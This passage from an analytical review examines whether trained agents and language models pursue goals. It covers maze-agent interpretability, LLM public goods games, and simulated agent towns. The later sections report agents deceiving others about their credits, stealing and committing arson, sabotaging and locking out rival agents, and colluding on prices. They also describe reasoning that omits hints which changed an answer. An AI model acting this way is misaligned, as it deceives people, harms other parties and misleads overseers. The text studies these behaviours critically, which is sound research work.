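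A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4 percent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to walk there. So cheese just behind a wall could attract the agent even when the route to it was long. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

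About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, which the researchers call channels. They inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing the activity of these 11 channels with their activity from a second maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The second figure is a control that shows how much the copying itself disturbs the agent. It also suggests that the channels carry some information besides the cheese's location.

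Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value was often enough to send the agent to the matching part of the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere. The agent was much harder to steer to some places, especially those far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

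These edits show that the policy uses the information in the channels, which a probe alone can't establish. They are weaker evidence that the researchers found a goal, because the channels may only record where the cheese is. In that case, the edit would make the policy act as if the cheese were somewhere it isn't.

Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this reading. They recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted that difference while the agent played. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference had no effect. If the difference set how strongly cheese attracts the agent, adding it should have made the agent go for cheese more often.

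More recently, researchers have looked for plans as well as goals. The Sokoban edits in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* changed the agent's plan, which is only its route to an outcome. To identify the goal, researchers would also need to block the planned route and see whether the agent makes a new plan for the same outcome. That would be better evidence of a goal than an agent following an edited route. In the maze, copying channels that don't track the cheese would provide the wrong-target comparison that the 2026 study of learned world models recommends.

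### A test for Gathering

The agents in Gathering that trained with scarce apples fired at their rivals more often. Training rewarded only apples, but the key collector shows that a policy can end up steering towards something that was only a means. The shooting could reflect at least three things:

- The policy steers towards apples and fires when a hit would bring more of them.
- The policy steers towards removing the rival, whether or not this brings apples.
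- The policy fires at anything red in front of it, since the rival always appears red.

To tell these apart, researchers could train perhaps 20 pairs of agents in a game where apples are scarce and removed agents stay out for a long time, then switch off learning. If the agents kept learning, useless shots would tend to disappear whatever goal the policy had learned, because they take time and earn no reward.

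The training maps should contain walls that block players but not beams, so that walls are familiar in the test. Some apples should always be out of reach behind walls, but the walls should never cut a player off from all the apples. The test maps would then change one thing at a time.

| Change in the test | Steers towards apples | Steers towards removing the rival | Fires at anything red |
|---|---|---|---|
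| Walls cut the rival off from all apples, but it stands in the line of fire | Rarely fires | Fires | Fires |
| A red post replaces the rival | Rarely fires | Rarely fires, if it can tell the two apart | Fires |
| The rival is cut off and visible, but the agent has to leave the apples to get a shot | Stays with the apples | Leaves to get a shot | Stays with the apples |

For comparison, each map also needs a version in which the rival can reach the apples. An agent that rarely fires in either version may be bad at aiming on that map.

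The first test is the most obvious but also the easiest to misread. An agent that fires at a walled-off rival may be steering towards apples without having learned that this rival can't take any. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating preferences from mistakes. If the agent ignores apples behind a wall but still fires at a rival behind one, it is harder to attribute the shooting to a failure to learn what walls do.

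The third test better distinguishes a goal from a reflex, because the agent has to give up apples and move into position before it can fire. If agents did this in most of the 20 training runs, that would be good evidence that this kind of training can produce a policy that steers towards removing the rival. It wouldn't show that the policy acts out of spite, since the key collector's persistence didn't require ill will towards anyone.

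Researchers could also edit the network, which would be easier than in the maze because the default Gathering network has only 64 hidden units. They could look for activity that tracks the rival's position, then copy it from another moment so that the network represents a rival on an empty square. If the agent fires at that square only when apples are near the square, the shooting still depends on apples. If it walks away from the apples to fire at a corner with no apples, the second explanation becomes much more likely.

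## "Calculated greed" in language models playing public goods games

Most of the agents discussed so far learned by playing the game in which researchers then observed them. Language models usually enter an economic game without having practised it. Developers first train them to predict text, mostly written by people, and then use reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as writing answers that people rate highly or solving mathematical problems. The points in an experiment are only words in the prompt and don't update the model, so, unlike the apples in Gathering, they can't explain how it came to act as it does.

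Li and Shirado (2025) found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that several models cooperated less when they reasoned before choosing. Whether "greed" is the right word depends on what the same models did in other games.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a fixed factor, and everyone gets an equal share of it, including those who paid nothing. A player who starts with *e* points and contributes *cᵢ* ends up with

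π*ᵢ* = *e* − *cᵢ* + *m* · Σ *cⱼ* / *N*,

where *N* is the size of the group and *m* is the factor, which lies between 1 and *N*.

Li and Shirado put players in groups of four and gave each player 100 points, which they could contribute in full or keep. Each contribution was doubled and split equally among the four players, so each received 50 points from it.

| Other players who contribute | Player contributes | Player keeps the points |
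|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Contributing leaves a player 50 points worse off whatever the others do, but if all four players contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with only 100 if they all keep their points. In the payoff sense, greed and fear are both 50.

### Fewer contributions after more reasoning

Li and Shirado explained these rules in the prompt and told the model that everything else was uncertain, including which strategies were good and whether there would be future interaction. They didn't give it a goal. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. They then had it write a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. With five or six steps, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps the rate was 0.33.

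In another test, GPT-4o answered, was told to reflect on its response and consider the outcomes, and then answered again. This lowered cooperation by 57.7 percent, to a rate of 0.33. Nearly all the first answers were contributions, so almost any change of answer would have lowered cooperation. A request to think again may also suggest that the first answer was wrong. But a model that answered at random would still contribute about half the time, so randomness alone doesn't explain a rate this low.

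The study also compared models without built-in reasoning to reasoning models from the same companies. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, contributed in 20 of 100 trials. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the study.

Finally, groups of four played ten rounds without knowing the number in advance. Groups of GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points and groups of o1 averaged 740. These figures seem to be the group's total gain beyond the points it was given, a gain that can't exceed 4,000. If so, GPT-4o contributed about 98 percent of the time and o1 about 19 percent. Including the 4,000 points that each group received, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740, a much smaller ratio than that between the reported figures.

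In groups with two copies of GPT-4o and two of o1, overall cooperation fell from 57.5 percent to below 50. GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

### Greed and the other games

Li and Shirado also tested the models in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can give 100 points to a partner, who receives double, and in the Dictator Game, where a player divides 100 points with a partner who has none. Reasoning models are marked with an R.

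| Model | Average share given, Dictator Game | Cooperated, Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributed, public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| o1 (R) | 42% | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (R) | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (R) | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking (R) | 32% | 96 | 93 |

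The reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still cooperated in 96 of 100 Prisoner's Dilemma trials, so reasoning need not lead to much defection. Defection doesn't require a reasoning model either, since DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3. The researchers let the models reply freely, so V3 might have written out some analysis before answering. That would make the distinction between the two kinds of model less clear, but it wouldn't explain Claude's results.

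The Dictator Game is the most direct test of greed, because an agent that wanted only points would give nothing. o1 gave nothing in only 16 percent of trials. DeepSeek-R1 gave away 28 points on average, though its partner received just one point for each point given. Yet it never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its partner would have received two points for each point given.

R1 also spent points on punishment. In one game, a player took points from another, and the model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. R1 did so in all 100 trials and o1 in 59, although neither gained points by it. An agent with a mild dislike of unequal outcomes, like the one built into Hughes and colleagues' reward, might behave roughly as R1 did. It would give to a partner with nothing and punish a player who had taken from someone else, but keep its points when it expected an equally rich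 partner to do the same. The results don't establish that R1 has such a preference, but they are more consistent with it than with greed.

### Sanctions and shared resources

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found lower contributions from reasoning models. In their game, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each copy gets 20 tokens per round, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. Before each round, every agent joins one of two groups. Members of one group get another 20 tokens that they can spend on sanctions. Each token spent either rewards another member by 1 or fines them 3.

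| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (R) | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium (R) | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low (R) | 9.3 |
| o1-preview (R) | 9.2 |
| o1-mini (R) | 5.4 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every other model, and people in the experiment the game is based on contributed 18.3. However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased. That trend is uncertain because contributions at high effort varied widely, but it is the opposite of what Li and Shirado found when they added steps to GPT-4o. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that seven free riders would earn. The agents punished each other a good deal, which reduces both sides' tokens, so neither a strong wish for tokens nor a lack of cooperation describes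 this result well.

DeepSeek-V3 is also hard to classify. It contributed over 70 percent of its tokens in the public goods game but cooperated in 3 percent of the Prisoner's Dilemma trials. If greed were a stable trait of the model, we would expect it to appear in both games.

A shared resource can also collapse without greed if agents don't foresee how their harvest will affect it. GovSim, the simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), puts five agents running on the same language model in charge of such a resource. Their ability to talk to each other was important for success, but even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs.

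*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes an intervention that tells the agents how much each can take before the resource shrinks. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can then take 10 tonnes each without shrinking the stock. An agent that takes 15 may want more than its share, or it may not have worked out the limit. Only the second kind of agent should change its behaviour when told the limit. *Cooperate or Collapse* reports that reasoning of this kind made the agents significantly better at preserving the resource, which suggests that they overused it partly because they didn't know the consequences. The added sentence mentions what happens "if everyone" exceeds the limit, which may also hint at what the researchers want, so it would be useful to compare it with a sentence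 that gives only the number.

### Tests on newer models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on ten cooperation games, three of them public goods games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models played only against fixed programs and the cheaper ones also played each other, so part of that range may come from their opponents. Three pairs of models with and without reasoning faced the same set of opponents:

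| Pair | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

Reasoning made almost no difference in the first two pairs, and R1 cooperated more than V3. Most of these games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated their length, so they don't directly contradict the earlier one-shot results, but they do show that reasoning doesn't always lower cooperation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, each cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time, and more often with partners who had a good reputation.

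Affonso suggests that some Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, because they often cooperated even in the final round, when no opponent could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57 percent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54 percent in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. But Opus 4.6 cooperated after 93 percent of its opponents' cooperative moves and after only 4.5 percent of their defections. A rule of copying the opponent's last move would also produce cooperation in the final round, because it ignores the round number. As Affonso acknowledges, the models may just not have applied the usual argument for defecting at the end.

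### Giving that helps nobody

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test on models from 2026. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. Unlike in many longer simulations, the agents had no characters to play.

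If each player contributes 20, each is certain to keep the other 20. If nobody contributes, each expects to keep 40 · (1 − *p*), which is 36 at a risk of 10 percent and 4 at a risk of 90 percent. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above one half. At zero risk, a contribution helps nobody, because the group gets nothing back from the pot. The table gives the average contribution, out of 40, at zero risk.

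| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a cash goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models paid in even though this helped no one, so generosity can't explain their contributions. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default, meaning only that the contribution stays nearly the same as the risk changes. The original prompt used the terms "climate account" and "disaster", but removing such language made little difference. Adding a sentence saying that only the player's own cash mattered cut contributions sharply in three of the four models.

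When the prompt includes that sentence, a low contribution isn't evidence that the model is greedy, because the prompt supplied the selfish aim. The models also followed that aim imperfectly. At a risk of 10 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20 each, although keeping everything would have earned more on average. Strong risk aversion could explain this. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly contributed less at low risk than at high risk.

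In separate questions under the original prompt, three of the models mostly identified which strategy paid more, but they hardly changed their contributions. So a model that can identify the selfish strategy won't necessarily play it. The study doesn't test the effect of reasoning directly, since it has no matched pairs of models with and without reasoning, and the Qwen and Grok models were versions without it. It also tried only one wording of the cash goal, with ten games per condition.

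### Other explanations for the drop

A reasoning model may treat the public goods game as an exercise with a known solution. Textbooks teach that a self-interested player should contribute nothing when the game is played once, and training on mathematical problems rewards finding the expected answer. In Affonso's data, GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated, used the word "equilibrium" three times as often as Claude Opus 4.6. This fits the textbook explanation, but a model could also use the word when it had other reasons for its decision.

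A better test would raise the factor from 2 to 5 in a group of four. Each 100 points contributed would then return 125 to the contributor, so a selfish player should contribute. A model that calculates its own payoff would start contributing, while one that recites the usual solution would still keep its points. It would also help to repeat the game with an instruction to maximise the group's total. If reasoning raised contributions under that instruction, its main effect would be to make the model better at whatever it interpreted its task to be.

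Li and Shirado's prompt leaves that task open, and GPT-4o seems to have done it itself. In one reported chain, its first step was to clarify the objective, and its fifth was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The prompt contained no such instruction, so the aim came from the text GPT-4o generated when asked to break the problem down. This supports the claim that step-by-step analysis can introduce a selfish aim, but one example doesn't show how many of the other chains contained a similar step.

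The prompts also always listed cooperation as Option A. A model that tends to pick the first option would look generous, and would look less generous if reasoning weakened that tendency. The tendency can't explain everything, because DeepSeek-V3 rarely chose Option A in the Prisoner's Dilemma but usually chose it in the punishment games. Affonso avoided the problem by randomising the labels and the order of the options.

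Li and Shirado also found that o1 cooperated somewhat more when it started with more points. Multiplying every amount by ten leaves the game's structure unchanged, since contributing still reduces a player's own payoff by half the endowment. An agent that simply maximised its expected points would therefore behave the same at either scale. Larger amounts might make the model draw on different examples from its training text, or make losing half seem less important because plenty would remain.

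It is harder to tell whether the models are imitating published experiments. People in public goods games contribute about 38 percent of their endowment on average, according to a review that Affonso cites, and their contributions usually decline over the rounds. GPT-4o's 96 percent and o1's 20 percent are both far from this average. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that contributions by Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose where human contributions declined. Teo's paper is a working draft on one family of small models, but its results also count against the idea that models copy typical human results. The models might still imitate the advice in articles about such experiments. To guard against this, Li and Shirado avoided telling the models in advance that the game would repeat.

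They also attribute the initial generosity to training on human feedback, which they say teaches models to be prosocial. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, compared seven small open models before and after such later stages of training. In a 200-round public goods game where each contributed point returned half a point to every player, as in Li and Shirado's game, the original models contributed 57 percent of the time and the fully trained ones 36 percent. This drop may not contradict the explanation, because the original models' contributions hardly changed with the payoffs, so many of their choices may have been close to random. Teo found that further training raised contributions in the first round, which is more like a one-shot game. The explanation may therefore hold for a first move but not for a long series of rounds.

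### The human study behind the phrase

"Spontaneous giving and calculated greed" (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) found that people who decided faster in a public goods game contributed more. Fast deciders may differ from slow ones in other ways, so the researchers also told some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long. Those under time pressure gave more, which the researchers took as evidence that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect.

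In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues published a *Registered Replication Report* in which 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment following a plan fixed in advance. When they compared everyone assigned to each condition, contributions differed by less than half a percentage point. When they counted only people who had kept to the time limits, the group under pressure gave about 10 points more. But this second comparison leaves out the roughly two thirds of people under pressure who answered too late, and those who answered in time may have been more cooperative to begin with. The comparison of everyone avoids this bias and gives no support to the claim that time pressure makes people more generous, but with so many late answers it is a weak test of fast decisions.

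Li and Shirado acknowledge that the interpretation of the human study is still debated. Their results for models don't depend on that interpretation, but the parallel with human psychology does. A language model without built-in reasoning is also a poor comparison for a hurried person, because it hasn't been made to decide faster than usual. The average response times of 1.85 seconds for GPT-4o and 25.89 seconds for o1 mostly reflect how much text each model generates.

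### When written reasoning explains a choice

"Calculated greed" is a claim about what reasoning does, so one place to look for greed is the text that models write before choosing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 private thoughts written by agents in a game where they lost nothing by helping others. It found explicit reasoning in favour of defection in 39.3 percent of the thoughts from OpenAI's o3 and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The study concludes that models like o3 failed to cooperate deliberately, but acknowledges that such text may rationalise a choice rather than determine it.

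Let *x* be the prompt, *r* the written reasoning and *a* the choice. A model that writes *r* first then reads it when it generates *a*, so the text can affect the choice. Whether it does depends on how far

P(*a* | *x*, *r*) differs from P(*a* | *x*, *r*′)

when a researcher replaces *r* with some other reasoning *r*′. If the two probabilities are the same for every reasonable replacement, the prompt has already settled the choice and the text explains nothing. A justification that a model writes after its choice can't have caused it at all.

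Fish and colleagues made such a replacement when they put warnings about price wars into the notes of pricing agents. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead changed the style of reasoning through training. They studied games of up to 500 rounds, in which models often cooperated less when they could see more of the past. They trained the small model Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term consequences from a public goods game. After this training, the model's cooperation when it could see a long history rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in four games, three of which the training examples didn't cover.

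This is fairly good evidence that the style of reasoning influences the choice, but 98 percent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may also have learned simply to cooperate. Liu and colleagues also tried removing the written reasoning. This often reduced the loss of cooperation, so in those cases the reasoning seems to have contributed to that loss.

Even reasoning that affects the choice can leave out an important cause. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Both models are also in Li and Shirado's table. If swapping Options A and B changed how often one of these models contributed, its reasoning might similarly discuss only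 the payoffs.

Researchers could usefully combine these tests on the chain with the self-interest step. They could keep the other steps and replace the last, which is about ensuring self-interest, with either a step about ensuring the best result for the group or a neutral sentence of the same length. If contributions recovered with the group aim but stayed low with the neutral sentence, the stated aim would affect the choice, but the earlier steps would be enough to lower cooperation without the self-interest step. If contributions recovered with both, the self-interest step would be responsible for much of the drop. If they stayed low in every version, the self-interest step would be a poor explanation of why GPT-4o kept its points.

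## Crime and sacrifice in simulated societies of language-model agents

A model in a public goods game can only contribute points to the pot or keep them. Emergence World, a simulated town, gives language models far more to do, including voting, writing blogs, stealing and setting fire to buildings. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five populations of ten agents for 15 days each. One population added 32 articles to its constitution and committed no crimes, while two died out. The researchers also assigned each agent a role, which makes it harder to tell how much of this behaviour came from the models.

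### Staying alive in Emergence World

The town has more than 40 locations, such as a town hall, a library and a police station, and follows the time and weather in New York. Agents act through more than 120 tools, which let them move, talk, search the internet or propose a law. At each turn, the prompt lists the agent's memories, relationships and needs. The most urgent need is energy, which falls constantly. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant.

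Three of the tools let agents commit crimes. An agent can punch another agent, steal up to ten credits from a nearby agent, or set fire to a building, which closes the building for four hours. The tool descriptions label these acts illegal or criminal, and the researchers say they included the tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas".

The prompt also gives agents reasons to steal, punch and commit arson. Agents can use stolen credits to buy energy, which is one of their needs. Punching is listed as a way to raise influence, another need, just before a warning that violence is criminal. According to the description of arson, an agent should use it only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This reads as a restriction, but it also suggests a motive to a model playing a character.

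### Results by model

Four of the worlds each ran on a single model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models rather than each company's best. They ran every configuration several times and say that the general pattern held, but their figures come from one run per world.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Violations, as a share of actions | Confirmed deceptions |
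|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | about 1.4% | 12 |

The figure of 1.4 percent follows from the separate rates for each model in the mixed world.

A population's crime rate didn't predict whether it survived. The Gemini agents committed crimes throughout the 15 days and all survived, while the Grok agents were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, but all ten died. Agents can die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the others, and this population never voted, so they must have run out of energy.

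The need for energy also does not explain most of the crime, at least in the mixed world. The counts there add up to 24 thefts, 55 fires and 158 assaults or threats, and only theft brings in credits. These counts are a little uncertain, since an appendix attributes 56 fires to one agent, Flora, twice as many as the main count gives her.

Press accounts of the study mentioned 683 crimes but disagreed on whether ten agents or a single agent had committed them. That number isn't in the text of the paper, which states totals for only two worlds. The Claude world had no crimes and the mixed world had 237 violations. The totals for the other three worlds appear only as curves. The researchers also had a language model label every action. Its counts are too high because it flagged attempts, mere mentions and other offences as well as all uses of the three criminal tools. It flagged 1,018 actions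 in the Gemini world, 600 in the mixed world and 414 in the Grok world. If the 683 crimes come from these runs, they must therefore belong to the Gemini world and its ten agents. Akkil and colleagues don't divide that world's total by agent. They do for the mixed world, where the worst offender committed 114 violations.

### What the role prompts asked for

Akkil and colleagues write that agents in the Claude world "spontaneously proposed and ratified" twelve measures on the first day, and describe joint research by two Claude agents in the mixed world as self-organised. The paper also includes the agents' role descriptions, which already outline much of this behaviour.

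| Agent | What it did | What its role told it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flora, Claude world | Proposed a tax on inactive agents | Push for taxes and penalties, and make doing nothing expensive |
| Flora, Grok world | Threatened Anchor with a remark about "tax evaders", then robbed it | The same |
| Anchor, Grok world | Hit back at an agent and spoke of punching "the complacency out" | Treat complacency as the enemy and use physical confrontations |
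| Lovely, mixed world | Built a monument to dead agents | Preserve shared history and create rituals |

The research has a similar source. Every agent's prompt calls scientific exploration the "richest calling" in the town, and the role of Kade, one of the two researchers, includes betting publicly on predictions and blogging the results.

Mira, whom press accounts described as experimenting on her human operators, is a more difficult case. Her assigned role was to run social experiments, set up trust tests and learn to predict agents well enough to "engineer specific outcomes". The paper states that all five worlds used this role but describes no experiment on operators, so it is unconfirmed whether the same prompt was used in the run where the incident occurred. If it was, the prompt would largely explain why Mira ran experiments, but not why she ran them on humans, because it mentions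 only other agents.

All five worlds used the same ten roles, yet the Claude agents committed no crimes and the Gemini agents committed many. The choice of model therefore made a large difference to how agents carried out their roles. For example, one Flora pursued her economic aims by proposing a law and another by robbery. But the study doesn't show what any of the models would have done without the roles. A control world in which every agent had the same neutral description would help to separate the influence of the model from that of the role.

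In the mixed world, only one model played each role, so the effects of role and model are harder to separate. Gemini played Flora, Mira and Anchor, all of whom had instructions to provoke or manipulate others. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations. Anchor, whose role most openly invited physical confrontation, committed only three. Neither the model nor an aggressive role was enough alone to produce much crime. Rotating the models through the roles over several runs would show how much each contributed.

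### Did the agents adopt each other's norms?

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and call this "normative drift". Their main evidence is that Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed world. However, the first rate averages over all ten roles and the second over three. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would remove this problem.

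They also point to Kade, a Claude agent that broke no rules in the Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora burned Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened her once and stole credits from her twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. Kade may have learned from its neighbours that crime was acceptable, but retaliation explains the episode at least as well. All three acts targeted Flora, and nobody in the Claude world had given Kade a similar reason to retaliate. If Kade had adopted the town's norms, we would expect it to also rob agents that had not harmed it.

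### Clean on crime, less clean on honesty

The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it a credit, when the credit records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues checked suspicious messages against these records, which are much better evidence than a language model's label. They rejected three of the 16 deceptions flagged in the Gemini world and couldn't settle another eight.

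The records show that the statements were false and that the sender stood to gain. They don't fully establish that the sender meant to deceive, but an honest mistake is less likely because each agent's prompt states its balance. A false message sent to five agents is counted five times, so the totals also depend on how many agents received each message. The 29 flags in the Claude world, 11 of them from declared experiments with false claims, came from only about six episodes.

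All six researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. They conclude that testing models one at a time isn't enough and that the field needs long simulations of many agents. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and dramatic differences between worlds help support it. The researchers have released their prompts and logs, so others can check the results.

### Conflict between agents with ordinary tasks

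Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents fought over ordinary programming work, without characters to play or a struggle to survive. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

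With every model, the agents soon treated obstruction by the others as deliberate. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and sometimes disguised their own work as another agent's. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, which often included an apology and a request for a human to decide. But Anthropic counts only the final outcome, so the 98 percent includes some episodes in which one agent had locked out the others before the truce.

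Each agent could carry out its instruction only if the others failed, so the fighting can be explained without assuming a wish to harm rivals. A mistaken belief about the others may also have contributed. Researchers could test this by telling all three agents at the start that different users had given them conflicting instructions. If the sabotage mostly disappeared, the mistaken belief would be a large part of the cause.

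Some of the other failures that Anthropic reports look selfish but may happen because the agents are similar. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In one test, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their part of the project the same name. In another, agents that shared a limited job queue and couldn't otherwise coordinate sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. If every agent responds to a delay by asking more often, the queue will flood even if none of them wants more than its share.

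Similarity between agents also makes it harder to interpret a pricing experiment in which Anthropic told three to eight agents to maximise profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed in writing on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board, and Anthropic says they still colluded. The written agreement is good evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are not, because competitors also match prices and copies of one model may arrive at the same number. For the version without a private channel, Anthropic reports neither the price level nor a forced price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used.

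Anthropic is otherwise fairly careful about generalizing from its results. It presents them as a few examples and early evidence, and expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and run on different models. It also says it only "suspects" why some models settle their conflicts and others don't.

### Welfare regard

Agents can also appear to care about each other. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. The others must be potential welfare subjects, meaning beings whose lives could go well or badly for them. Whether language models are such beings is contested, and the study leaves the question open.

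Cassel and colleagues used seven settings to test Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each model acted towards copies of itself and towards the other four. The table describes four of the settings and uses the models' family names, such as Claude and GPT.

| Role of the tested model | Situation | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | An agent working under it receives hostile comments on its code | Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted it 43% of the time, but no model reported the reviewer in more than 10% of trials |
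| Peer | An agent on a shared channel says it is struggling with a proof | The same three models offered comfort or praise 14% of the time, and Gemini offered practical help in 29% of sessions |
| Coworker | The model's own jobs fill a shared queue, so another agent can't run any | Grok gave up places most often, with 17 points between the highest and lowest models |
| Researcher | A user asks for an experiment that might harm the model it studies | In experiments with impossible tasks, Claude gave the subject a way to leave 29% of the time, GPT 18% and Gemini 2% |

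Averaged over all settings, Claude showed the most regard and GPT the least, but the results varied so much that a single trait called "caring" would describe them poorly. Grok came second to last overall but was the most willing to give up its place in the queue. Claude was more generous with kind words than with resources, and it showed more regard when helping required a smaller sacrifice.

Cassel and colleagues say they measure only *apparent* welfare regard, because behaviour that looks considerate may have another cause. A model might share resources to further a larger goal, or add protections to an experiment because it avoids anything that resembles harm, whoever the subject is.

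Some results suggest that social conventions play a part. Models added more protections when the user described the work as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research. Claude sometimes ended an experiment with a message that explained the test and thanked the subject, as researchers do with human volunteers. It also described one design as following rules for experiments on animals. A model could learn these customs from human writing without concern for the model it was testing, though a person who follows the same customs may also be concerned for the subject.

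Claude and Gemini also showed more regard for agents from their own model family, while Grok showed less for its own. Across settings, the difference between own and other families was up to 13 points. Cassel and colleagues suggest that a model might identify with its family, respond to the label as a sign of group membership, or have better grounds for trusting a similar model, but they don't claim to know the reason. In 10 percent of cases where the other agent was also Claude, Claude admitted being influenced by this. It denied it in 3 percent, and in most cases it didn't mention identity.

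The study names three ways to look for the cause: examining the network's internal activity, testing what models can report about themselves, and changing one feature of a situation at a time to explain a particular choice. Cassel and colleagues used none of them to identify a motive. They have ties to Anthropic, whose model, Claude, came first in their ranking, but they don't present it as proof that Claude cares about other models.

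### The dispute over sacrifice

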